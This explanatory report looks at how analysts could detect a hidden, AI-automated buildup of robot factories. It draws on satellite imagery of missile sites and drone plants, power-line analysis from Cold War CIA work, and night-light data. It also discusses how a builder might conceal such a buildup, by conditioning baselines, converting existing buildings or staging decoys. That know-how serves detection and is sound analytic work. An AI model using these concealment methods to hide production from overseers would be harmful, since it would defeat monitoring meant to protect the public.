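# Observable signatures of a covert automated industrial buildup

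## What a covert automated buildup would have to hide

A covert automated buildup is a concealed expansion of production in which AI-run machines do most of the work. A state, a company or a smaller organisation might attempt one to make weapons, or to gain economic power through more factories and robots, which could later be used to make weapons. The idea draws on a recent forecast that robots, once AI controls them well enough, will build more robots and factories very quickly. It also draws on the work of nuclear inspectors, intelligence analysts and sanctions officials, who have spent decades working out what happens inside closed sites from the electricity, heat, goods and people that pass in and out.

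No covert automated buildup is known to have happened. The robots it would need are only starting to reach factories, and most of those on sale still do little useful work. Any account of its outward signs is therefore inferred from related cases such as secret weapons programmes, smuggling networks and ordinary factories.

### Its near neighbours

Ordinary industrial growth can be just as fast. Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which nobody hid, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, according to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a study from the research institute Epoch AI. Commercial secrecy slightly blurs the line between ordinary and covert growth, since every manufacturer guards its process and many don't disclose their orders. A buildup is covert when somebody takes steps to make outsiders misjudge whether the production exists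 or how much of it there is.

A state could instead build openly and hide only the purpose. For example, it could put up a robot factory in plain view, announce that it makes warehouse machines, and intend to use it for drones. Satellite images would quickly reveal the factory but not its intended use. A real programme could also hide some of its production, for example by running an open plant that reports only a third of its output.

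"Undeclared" is a legal category for nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, calls a facility undeclared if a state was required to report it under its safeguards agreement and did not, even if the site has closed or is still under construction. An inspector who finds an unreported enrichment plant has therefore found a violation, whatever the owner says about it. No treaty requires anyone to report robot factories, so finding an unreported one does not by itself establish a violation. This makes the analyst's job harder than it may look from the nuclear precedents.

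### Signatures, indicators and baselines

Suppose a family runs an unlicensed bakery from its kitchen. Flour arrives by the sack, the oven warms the wall shared with the neighbours, the electricity bill rises and strangers come to the door at dawn. Each of these is a *signature*, a physical or recorded trace that an activity leaves and an outsider can measure. An *indicator* is a signature that an observer tracks and compares with what is normal. The flour becomes one if a neighbour counts the sacks every week and compares the count with what a household usually buys. The *baseline* is the normal level and its usual variation, including the extra flour before Christmas.

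*Distinguishability* is how well a signature separates the hidden activity from innocent ones, which for a covert buildup means ordinary civilian industry. If someone is secretly running a bakery at home, large flour purchases are a poor signature, because a large family that likes bread also buys a lot of flour. A commercial dough mixer in the hallway is a much better one. The oven is ambiguous because it cooks both the family's dinner and the bread for sale. The same problem arises between states with *dual-use* equipment, which suits both civilian and military purposes. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A general-purpose robot is even harder to classify, because the same machine can assemble washing machines and drones on the same day.

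Military operations security uses much the same vocabulary. *OPSEC Indicators*, a US military text on the subject, describes an analyst who spots ground equipment peculiar to strategic bombers at a fighter base, concludes that bombers have come or are coming, and looks for other signs to check. The text also warns that departures from a normal profile attract attention in themselves. *JP 3-13.3*, newer US doctrine, tells units to establish their own "baseline signature" and look for changes in it. Its examples of telltale signs include orders for unusual volumes of supplies and guards so conspicuous that they reveal the importance of what they protect. Both documents mention conditioning an adversary so that a new communications network does not stand out when it appears. A builder could try the same with factories, raising the baseline for years before starting any covert work.

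Nuclear inspectors have gone furthest in grading signs. The IAEA keeps an internal encyclopedia of the nuclear fuel cycle, the Physical Model, and rates each indicator in it strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to one step of the cycle. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*, argue that inspectors should also consider how necessary an item is. Centrifuge rotors can use maraging steel or carbon fibre, for example, so neither material is necessary. Both tests also work well for robot production. Electricity is necessary for any robot factory but hardly specific to one, since every other factory needs it too. A crate of finished humanoid robots is among the most specific evidence possible, but a careful builder would keep it out of sight.

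### Why anyone expects fast growth

Labour usually limits industrial growth, because a country can build a factory in a year or two but cannot add workers as quickly. Robots that could do all factory work, including building more robots and factories, would remove that limit, and each generation of robots would build a larger one. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, calls the result an industrial explosion and tentatively estimates an initial doubling time of about a year for the number of robots, or for productive capacity generally.

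The estimate rests on two calculations. The first is how long industry would take to produce as much value as its physical capital is worth. US manufacturing in 2022 used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value (the note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake), so if all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in roughly two years. Running factories day and night should more than offset the labour costs this calculation omits, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four, which gives a doubling time of a year or less.

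Davidson and Hadshar have less trust in their calculation that starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A humanoid working three times the hours at twice the average productivity does $240,000 of work a year, so at a cost of around $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factory space, and new factories cost far more, especially when built in a hurry. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the payback time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one, reasoning that AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

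The paper calls itself a rough research note and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods. Its main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends on "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The difference matters a great deal for anyone watching for a buildup, because over six years annual doubling multiplies capacity by 64, while doubling every three years multiplies it by four.

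The first calculation also counts a dollar of biscuits the same as a dollar of lathes, although only lathes can be used to build more factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) addresses this with input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, took the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, replaced human labour with robots and computing, and solved for the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. In this model, output doubles roughly every year. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to work in extra factories.

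The estimated doubling time is fairly robust within the model's assumptions. Binder's full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 1.2 years if machines run as much as they do now and about ten and a half months if plants staff every shift. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the first figure only to 2.1 years. Costlier mining and fuel, combined with realistic construction delays, bring the every-shift figure back to 1.2 years. An economy that reinvests half its output instead of all of it doubles in about 20 months. A later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which lets production methods adapt to a workforce of machines, gives four to eight months.

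The one-year figure, however, assumes AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. It also assumes an economy already concentrated on machinery, metals and construction. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chip production, with its long lead times, could delay the whole expansion. Binder answered that chips are too small a share of the capital to do so, but conceded that there might be a bottleneck within one of the broader sectors in the tables.

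These whole-economy calculations leave out a hidden programme's choice between buying steel, machine tools and chips from outside and making them itself. Buying them may let it grow faster at first than any self-sufficient economy could, but every purchase appears in another organisation's records. If it makes them itself, it must also hide mines, smelters and power stations.

A covert buildup still has an obvious attraction. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, and that a small country with automated factories could outgun a much more populous one without them. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI but still achieve industrial dominance. The head start is worth most if rivals don't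 notice it, because a rival that notices early can copy the buildup or try to stop it.

### How many robots the world makes now

Denain and Rivière estimated 2025 output for five types of robot and how fast each had been growing since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
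| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière advise against reading the humanoid row as an explosion already under way, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is easy and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They consider growth in four-legged robots, which firms buy for inspection and security, a better guide. Their figures also leave out robots building robots, so they show what ordinary management achieves. War can speed up growth. US fighter aircraft production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. But sustained growth requires new factories, which take six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries.

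Even open production of humanoid robots is hard to count. For 2025, Omdia put shipments at just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), while Interact Analysis put production at more than 20,000, with about a tenth of those robots in real-world jobs (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*). For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments, with 60,000 projected for the year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 and projects over 50,000. Shipments differ from production, and firms disagree about what counts as a humanoid, but an observer's baseline is still uncertain by several thousand machines a year, even when the makers are trying to be noticed.

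### The reference case

We compare signatures using one hypothetical buildup. In this reference case, a hidden programme makes 100,000 humanoid robots in its first year and doubles its output every year after that. A 100-megawatt data centre runs the robots. In its fourth year, the programme makes 800,000 robots, bringing the total to 1.5 million.

First-year humanoid output in the reference case is five to eight times world output in 2025 and roughly twice the projections for 2026, a gap far larger than the disagreements between market researchers. The buildup would be much more conspicuous outside China. If Chinese makers account for 97% of shipments, all other makers together shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in the first half of 2026. It would be easier to hide inside China, where IDC (2026) expects several companies to reach capacities in the tens of thousands a year. IDC also forecasts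 worldwide shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030. The reference case passes that level in its fourth year, when it would also need more precision gearboxes than the world now makes.

Yearly doubling is a demanding assumption because each year's new capacity has to equal all the capacity that already exists. If a factory takes two years to build, work on the halls for year three must begin by the start of year one. Assuming that the robots are humanoids is also a simplification. Both Forethought and Binder expect purpose-built machines to do much of the work more cheaply, so a real programme would probably use a mixture of robotic arms, vehicles and odd-looking machines that are harder to count.

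To exist at all, the reference case needs:

- floor space, both for assembling robots and for the work the robots then do;
- electric power for the factories, for charging the robots and for the data centre;
- cooling, because nearly all of that power ends up as heat;
- machine tools, presses, gearboxes and the other equipment of a robot factory;
- minerals, from bulk steel, aluminium and copper to the rare earths in motor magnets;
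- chips, in the data centre and in the robots themselves;
- people, who would be scarce on the production line but would still have to design the plants, pour the concrete, place the orders, drive the lorries and guard the gate.

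## Buildings and construction seen from above

Floor space is the first requirement in the reference case, and a large factory is hard to hide because its roof is visible from above. Commercial satellites now photograph most places often enough for a student to follow a building site from bare earth to finished factory. An analyst who finds a new building must still infer its purpose, its capacity and its actual output, and satellite images give weaker evidence for each of these than for the one before.

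### How satellites record a building site

The resolution of an optical satellite's photographs is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, have a resolution of ten metres. At that resolution, a factory hall of 38,000 square metres fills about 380 pixels, while a lorry is smaller than one pixel. Satellites with sharper images can pick out single vehicles but cover less ground, so analysts usually search coarse images first and then order sharp ones of the places that look interesting.

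Revisit time, the gap between two pictures of the same spot, matters as much. The American spy satellite that photographed China's Chengdu aircraft plant in 1982 recorded on film, which dropped to Earth in capsules after days or weeks. *What Satellite Imagery Can Tell Us About China's Military Build Up* (Dahm, 2026) gives a modern comparison from Woody Island, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, where one commercial picture shows an empty apron and another from about three hours later shows two bombers on it.

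Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night, which optical cameras can't do. They send out their own radio pulses, which pass through cloud, and record how strongly the ground reflects them. Flat desert looks dark in a radar image, while buildings, walls and graded roads look bright. Most of these satellites use synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along the orbit to give much finer detail than a small antenna could otherwise provide.

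A single image rarely proves much, so most of the work is comparing images from different dates. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six years of radar and Sentinel-2 images of Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex two kilometres south of Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. CSIS found heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, then a quieter period, and from January 2026 more road activity than ever before. In 2026 the radar reflections grew stronger while the area of bare soil shrank. New digging would have exposed more soil, so CSIS attributed the change to traffic and hard surfaces. Sharp photographs from July and August showed fresh concrete and flattened heaps of excavated rock, which suggested that Iran had moved from digging tunnels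 to building inside them.

### Missile silos under domes

In July 2021, *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) reported that Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, had identified 120 intercontinental missile silos under construction in a grid across hundreds of square kilometres of desert near Yumen, China. Lendon reported for CNN that the researchers had compared images from the past week with images from the previous four months. Jeffrey Lewis, Eveleth's colleague, told Sensors and Systems that nobody could have found the field without frequent images of wide areas.

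The builders had covered many of the silos with inflatable domes like those over indoor tennis courts, each about 4,125 square metres in area. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, analysts recognised the domes because they had already seen similar ones at a missile training site near Jilantai, so the domes revealed where the silos were. Secrecy may not have been their main purpose, since they also keep wet concrete from freezing and sand from blowing in.

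Some pictures from before the shelters went up show curved sections of what looks like silo wall. A radar satellite imaged one domed shelter in July 2021, and enough of the signal passed through the fabric to show the frame of the airlock and vague outlines beneath. A steel factory roof would have blocked the signal. By late 2021 the builders had taken down more than 40 shelters, exposing what appeared to be silo hatches and access roads wide enough for missile transporters to turn.

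Federation analysts found another 110 silos near Hami, and a US Air Force institute publicised a third field with at least 29, of which 13 had domes, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. China's state-owned *Global Times* repeated a suggestion that the holes were foundations for wind turbines, Arise News reported. This was worth checking because the federation's analysts had found a site elsewhere in China with similar spacing that sharper images showed to be a wind farm, with much smaller structures. They kept writing "suspected" silos and warned against confirmation bias. A Pentagon report in December 2025 supported their suspicion, saying China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into silos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China expands nuclear warhead manufacturing capacity, research finds*.

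Silo fields suit this method unusually well because they repeat one odd shape a hundred times in an empty desert, and because analysts had a known example to compare them with. Analysts looking for a covert robot factory would have no known example to use.

### What a building is for

Weapons plants often have features that few civilian factories need, usually because something inside might explode. Two researchers who studied al-Duwadimi, a Saudi missile plant, concluded that a new building there houses casting pits, wells where workers pour solid fuel into motor casings to harden. Apparent blast walls stand on either side of the building, according to ChinaTechNews' *Saudi expanding missile factory to build long-range, more powerful missiles* (2026). Analysts of Chinese warhead plants look for blast chambers and specialised chemical stores, match them with declassified documents and academic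 papers, and compare the sites with similar ones in other countries.

A robot factory has few features that identify it from above. It doesn't need blast walls unless the robots are armed, and it looks much like a distribution warehouse, with a flat roof and loading docks. Analysts often judge how busy a factory is by the cars outside. The best clue to a lights-out factory may be a car park that is very small for the amount of roof and lorry traffic, but an automated warehouse would look the same. The programme's data centre would be easier to recognise because of its cooling equipment, and thermal images could show whether a hall was in use.

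Documents often identify a building when satellite images cannot. In November 2025 CNN published a study of 136 Chinese sites connected with missiles, reproduced in Rawabet Center's *'A new arms race'*. The reporters started with public information on China's two big state-owned missile contractors and their subsidiaries, then searched government notices for construction projects. One notice mentioned a project in Shaanxi province belonging to a well-known maker of solid-fuel rockets, and others gave its size and rough location. The reporters used these notices to work out the exact coordinates, where satellite images already showed blast walls. They then measured the floor space added at each of the 136 sites every year since 2020.

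CNN found that 65 of 99 Chinese sites linked to missile manufacturing had expanded, as had 22 of 37 bases of the Rocket Force, the branch of China's military that operates its land-based missiles. Together the sites had gained more than two million square metres of floor space by late 2025, and the pace nearly doubled in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some of the sites look unremarkable from above, and CNN identified one, a test site in the mountains near Xi'an, from a notice that named the organisations involved in building it. The study is good evidence of growth at sites whose owners were already under suspicion, but much weaker evidence of how many sites an analyst could find without such documents. A covert builder would avoid publishing these notices, or would issue them through a company with no military ties.

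Even at a known weapons plant, the purpose of a building can remain unclear. In July 2024 construction began across part of North Korea's Chamjin missile factory, and one renovated hall acquired a tall, narrow annex without windows. John Ford, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, used the annex's shadow to calculate that it was about 65 metres long, 18 wide and 15 tall, Defense News reported in July 2025. A building's height equals the length of its shadow on level ground multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, and that angle can be calculated from the date, time and place of the picture.

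The annex may be a place to test long objects upright, and Ford could think of little besides missiles that would need this. But it is too short for North Korea's largest missiles. Ford's best guess was that workers would raise the launch tubes of air-defence trucks there, though they might also test whole missiles of a smaller type. Colin Zwirko of NK News raised the possibility of a new engine for satellite launchers, but doubted that North Korea needed a plant to mass-produce it. Work at the site had also stopped and restarted, which in North Korea may mean only that money ran short or that the leader changed his mind. Observers did not expect a firm answer until Kim Jong-Un visited and state media published photographs from inside.

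The uncertainty matters more at Pickaxe Mountain. Iran announced a centrifuge assembly plant there in 2020, but the tunnels could also house uranium enrichment or replace weapons-related workshops that American and Israeli strikes destroyed in 2025. Israeli intelligence reportedly said that Iran had already moved centrifuges in. The CSIS analysts could not confirm or refute this, but they doubted that enrichment had begun because they saw only construction vehicles and no increase in security. That inference is reasonable for a site still under construction, but it would be less reliable for a finished automated plant, where few people would come or go.

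### From floor space to output

The best-documented recent case of rapid military factory growth is in Yelabuga, an industrial zone in Russia's Tatarstan region, where a factory makes Russian versions of Iran's Shahed attack drones. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) follows the site in satellite images from late 2021 to February 2026. The factory began with two halls of 38,000 square metres each, which were already under construction for another project by March 2021. Their exteriors were largely complete by April 2022, and paving and equipment deliveries followed that August. In the summer of 2023, workers began building a security wall, and shipping containers accumulated between the halls. The wall was complete by September, and Bermudez and colleagues judge that regular production was under way by then.

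Workers built two more halls, of 22,300 and 19,300 square metres, between about March and September 2024. They connected them to the original pair with covered walkways the next month and extended the wall to enclose them in February 2025. Bermudez and colleagues treat the wall as clear evidence that the new halls belong to the factory. Elsewhere in the complex, workers had buried a concrete structure under earth by September 2025. It looks like a store for explosives, possibly warheads. Bermudez and colleagues could not explain some changes, such as a walkway that workers put up and took down within weeks. By early 2026 the complex had grown to 17 facilities with up to 116 buildings, including housing for perhaps 20,000 workers.

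The images showed construction well, and showed fairly well which buildings belonged together. Bermudez and colleagues cite reports of more than 5,500 drones a month but say that imagery alone cannot confirm production rates or specific models. They infer continuing production from parked cars, lorries and tracks in the snow. Russia later made part of the analysts' job easier by showing the factory publicly. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told CNN that this reflected growing confidence about production (RNZ carried the interview in 2025).

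Estimates of capacity usually depend on other evidence in the same way. Dahm identified about 350,000 square metres of extra manufacturing space at the Chengdu plant and said it supports existing estimates of roughly 100 J-20 fighters a year. The floor space makes those estimates plausible but is not enough to derive them. Dahm also expects, based on growth at several plants, that China will have the capacity to build 300 fighters a year from 2027, though he grants that some of it may stand idle. Construction can also continue while output slows. China's warhead plants kept expanding after 2024 even though, according to the Pentagon, warhead production slowed. Renny Babiarz, who led the analysis of the plants, said the work could be for producing more warheads or modernising old ones.

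Counting the finished trucks parked outside a factory can give a minimum figure for output, since others may be indoors or may have left between images. *China expands DF-26 launcher inventory*, by Biggers, counts 59 missile-launcher trucks at a Beijing factory in a radar image from September 2024. Other images from 2023 and 2024 suggested that the plant had assembled at least 72, enough for two brigades. The Pentagon had put China's stock of this launcher at 250 at the end of 2022, and the Federation of American Scientists thought that figure probably included trucks still at the factory. But monthly images from 2022 mostly showed a single launcher there. Biggers concluded that the Pentagon had counted launchers in active units, since seven brigades of 36 come to 252.

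Robots are shipped in crates, so unlike launchers, which are large vehicles, they don't need parking space. If a lorry holds 50 robots, the reference case's first-year output of 100,000 would fill five or six lorries a day, which would be normal traffic for a furniture warehouse.

A builder can also mislead observers by leaving equipment in plain view. Dahm noted that Chinese prototype fighters had been parked in the open at a remote test base, and suggested that China, knowing satellites are overhead, might sometimes leave in view what it wants foreigners to discuss. A covert programme could park a few hundred old robots outside one plant to draw attention away from another.

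### Buildings that were already there

The easiest way to avoid visible construction is to take over an existing building. In 2022 the drone company Aeroscan bought Italmas, a three-storey shopping centre in the Russian city of Izhevsk, with cafés, a cinema and a bathhouse. Local people knew about the plan, since Aeroscan gave tenants notice to leave and nearly 5,000 people signed a petition against the drone factory within two weeks (Dixon, *In home of Kalashnikov, Russians fight plan*). In February 2023 visitors found two of the three entrances shut and a metal detector at the other (7x7, *Drones attack a bathhouse*, 2023). By September a third mall in the city was due for conversion, The Moscow Times (2023) reported.

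Converting an existing building into a factory need not change its roof. *Satellite Images Suggest Russia Is Ramping Up Production Capacity* (Ovsyaniy, 2023) compared satellite images to find new halls at several Russian arms plants, but relied on press reports and a televised visit by Vladimir Putin for information on a converted shopping mall in Izhevsk. A fire in February 2024 exposed another converted shopping centre in the city, Novy Dom. According to Euromaidan Press' *Major Russian drone maker expands production to Ryazan shopping center* (2025), officials called it a factory for cleaning products, although it had been openly recruiting people to make drones. Investigators can sometimes identify a factory from its products. Militarnyi's *Russia Ramps Up Production of Shahed Drone Clones at New Izhevsk Facility* describes how serial marks and engine types in wreckage distinguish drones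 made in Izhevsk from those made at Yelabuga. This method works only after the products have been used, which may be too late to reveal a secret buildup.

Converting existing buildings hides the start of a buildup much better than its continuation. A mall's columns, low ceilings and neighbours limit its use, and a programme that doubles every year would use up the suitable empty buildings in most regions within a few years.

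Building underground hides a facility's roof but produces waste rock, and analysts can estimate the size of a tunnel complex from its spoil heaps. CSIS warns, however, that the heaps show neither layout nor depth, because a tunnel yields the same volume of rock whether it runs up, down or level. A programme that dug 180,000 square metres of halls with five-metre ceilings would have to remove 900,000 cubic metres of rock. That would cover about a dozen football pitches ten metres deep, even before allowing for the extra volume of broken rock. The builder could carry the rock away or pass it off as mine waste, but both would take time and a great many lorries.

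### Floor space in the reference case

No robot factory has published both its output and floor area in a form that would settle how much space the reference case needs, so the Yelabuga drone factory is used here as a rough substitute. Its four main halls cover 117,600 square metres. At 5,500 drones a month, or 66,000 a year, that is about 1.8 square metres for each drone made per year. Walkways connect the factory to four support facilities to the north, with six buildings in total. Including them adds 134,500 square metres and raises the figure to 3.8. Applying these two ratios to robots gives the following areas.

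| Year | Robots made | Main halls only | With support buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.18 million m² | 0.38 million m² |
| 2 | 200,000 | 0.36 million m² | 0.76 million m² |
| 3 | 400,000 | 0.71 million m² | 1.5 million m² |
| 4 | 800,000 | 1.4 million m² | 3.1 million m² |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. A humanoid takes up less room than a drone with a 2.5-metre wingspan, but it has dozens of joints, each with a motor and usually a gearbox, and a builder that made these parts itself would need many more halls. Yelabuga also makes cheap decoys, which may inflate its output figure. Robots working through the night might need less space than people, though Yelabuga reportedly already runs long shifts.

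The robots also need somewhere to work. Yelabuga's main and support buildings provide a little more than ten square metres for each worker its housing could hold. At only ten square metres each, the 1.5 million robots in the fourth year would need 15 million square metres, more than seven times the floor space CNN found added at 136 missile sites over nearly six years. Some robots would work outdoors or take over jobs in existing factories, so the new construction could be much smaller. But if a programme built all of its own workplaces, they would be far harder to hide than the plants that made the robots.

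In China, the buildings from the first year of the reference case would not stand out by size. Dahm describes a new aircraft plant on farmland north of Shenyang with about 370,000 square metres of manufacturing space, including a single hall of 230,000, which would be big enough for the first year's main halls. China's 17 big satellite plants can make more than 5,000 satellites a year, up from a few hundred three years earlier, according to Newsroom America (2026). An observer who flagged every large, fast-growing factory in China would raise mostly false alarms. By the fourth year the programme would need four to eight plants the size of the one near Shenyang, which it could still scatter among industrial zones.

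New construction is harder to hide in a smaller country, though putting it in an industrial zone helps there too. The zone at Yelabuga had been expanding gradually since 1986, and an outsider with no tip about drones would have seen an ordinary industrial zone growing faster after 2022.

A buildup that doubles its capacity every year would always have an unusually large amount of floor space under construction or awaiting equipment. Three of Yelabuga's support facilities took between 16 and 21 months from the start of construction to operation, including nine to twelve months of work after the outside was finished. At that pace, this space would be roughly one and a half to two and a half times the space already in use. Even at the eight months of Tesla's Shanghai plant, it would be more than half the space in use. An ordinary manufacturer may reach such a ratio once, when it opens a second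 plant, but rarely year after year.

But to notice the pattern, an analyst would have to know which sites belonged to the same programme. Similar buildings could help show this, because a builder in a hurry reuses designs. Bermudez and colleagues suspected that a new set of warehouses at Yelabuga served drone production partly because it resembled two others, and analysts linked China's silo fields to Jilantai by their identical domes. Once an analyst had identified one robot plant by other means, they could search for others with the same layout. A careful builder could vary the designs, but this would slow construction somewhat.

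## Electricity use and light at night

A robot factory uses far more electricity than the distribution warehouse it resembles from above. Its power usually arrives through pylons and transformers that stand in the open, so an analyst who has found a suspicious building can often estimate how much power it could draw. Factories and the towns around them also give off light at night, and economists already use satellite measurements of that light to check the economic growth that governments report.

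### Routes to a site's power use

Overhead lines are the easiest evidence to collect without help from the host state. A standard three-phase line delivers power of roughly √3 × voltage × current. Taller pylons, longer insulators and wider clearings through woodland all indicate a higher voltage, but a photograph can't show the current. At 110 kilovolts and an assumed 500 amperes, one line delivers about 95 megawatts, nearly enough for the reference case's data centre. Engineers usually build spare lines in case one fails, so adding up every visible line gives an upper limit on consumption. A builder could bury the cables at much greater cost, though the transformers would probably still stand outdoors.

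Electricity meters give a far better figure, but the host controls them. Chinese authorities have used unusual electricity consumption to look for illegal bitcoin mines, according to Forkast, a digital-currency news site. A foreign analyst could get such readings only through the host's cooperation, a leak or a hack. Grid operators in countries with open electricity markets publish demand by region, often by the hour, but seldom by customer. A new 100-megawatt load raises demand by 1% in a region that uses 10,000 megawatts, and a cold week can raise it by more.

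An analyst can estimate the electricity used by hidden sites by taking the published figure for a region's generation and subtracting what its towns, railways and known industries should use. This works only if the host publishes honest figures, and a small percentage error in the total can be a large error in the remainder. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), a US intelligence report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, put the generating capacity available in the Urals at 6,500 megawatts. An error of 5% in that figure would be 325 megawatts, enough to hide three of the reference case's data centres.

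A builder can keep the load off the grid by generating power on site, but an observer might then see the power station. In August 1957 an American U-2 spy plane photographed a secret atomic complex near Tomsk in Siberia. The complex had its own power plant of about 400 megawatts as well as connections to the regional grid, the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods*. Before the flight, a former resident had described coal trains entering the closed area and three big chimneys giving off black smoke, although his interrogator thought he had a very poor memory. The photographs showed the size of the complex but not how long each part had been running. A defector from a military construction brigade supplied much of that information the following spring.

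### The photograph of the Urals control room

The CIA combined several of these methods in the Urals, where the Soviet Union treated the power supply as a secret. The agency's analysts were interested in three sites: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk and a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose they did not know. Electricity mattered because an enrichment plant's output is proportional to the power it uses.

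In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA engineer who had once controlled greater Boston's electricity supply, found a picture in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the Sverdlovsk control room that ran the Urals grid. A huge wall diagram showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture's edges. Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room and doubted that anyone could read the diagram. His colleague Lowenhaupt, who tells the story in *The Decryption of a Picture*, pestered him for days until he tried.

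Reeves began with a long panel in the lower left corner. He recognised its pattern of lines from a Soviet trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station, an unusual plant with 24 small generators. Soviet publications also mentioned two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation south of Sverdlovsk. He followed those lines across the picture to the substation, then followed a third line from there to a large power station in the south Urals.

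Reeves could now check his reading of the symbols. If certain dots stood for generators, the south Urals station had eight and another, north of Sverdlovsk, had five. A British delegation had visited both in 1957 and reported the same numbers. He concluded that north was roughly to the left on the diagram, which mostly showed only the 110- and 220-kilovolt lines.

Filling in the rest took three months, and working out the implications took two more. Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. Camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union photographed some power lines, visible as cuts through forest. A second copy of the *Ogonëk* picture, cropped slightly higher, revealed another substation. Large substations that were not needed to supply a city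 were the likely atomic sites.

The technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the picture showed only one reaching Sverdlovsk from the north. A book celebrating forty years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. The press had therefore misreported where the first line ended.

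In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. Seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied the site, and together they would deliver that much if each carried about 400 amperes. Reeves could work out the currents by calculating how power would divide among the lines, given the output of the generators connected to them. He put the Kyshtym reactor at 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30%, and the unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 megawatts. A U-2 photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk that July, but cloud covered Kyshtym. Detailed study of the pictures showed that his estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk was about 10% too high.

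The power estimates did not reveal what the third site, near Nizhnyaya Tura, did. U-2 photographs showed that it assembled and stored nuclear weapons, which takes far less electricity than enriching uranium. A robot assembly plant would use far less too, so its purpose would be similarly hard to identify from power estimates. The CIA also began with suspected sites, and Soviet engineers kept publishing the lengths of new power lines and the numbers of generators. A modern secret programme might publish less, though analysts now have much better images.

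The 1961 report shows how much harder it is to start from a power supply and look for an unknown user. Its analysts were asked to search part of the Urals for new industry that might explain the large power capacity there. They found none in the cloud-free areas and wrote that the search "proved fruitless". Near the town of Arti they saw what were probably two 110-kilovolt lines running under cloud towards a place where maps showed no industry that would need them. Limited evidence suggested a chemical plant. The report also lists a 400-megawatt power station at Kamensk, which according to Lowenhaupt mainly supplied an aluminium plant, so an analyst who treated every large power supply as suspicious would have spent a lot of time investigating ordinary industry.

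### Light as a check on official figures

People use more light as they grow richer. Nearly everything they consume in the evening needs lighting, as does much investment, according to research quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). Economists therefore estimate the percentage change in GDP that goes with a 1% change in light, called the elasticity, and use it to judge growth where official statistics are missing or doubtful.

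Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared satellite data on night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with the growth their governments reported. If light grows by 10% in both a democracy and an autocracy, but the democracy reports GDP growth of 3% and the autocracy 4%, the extra percentage point is exaggeration, provided light follows real output equally closely in both. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

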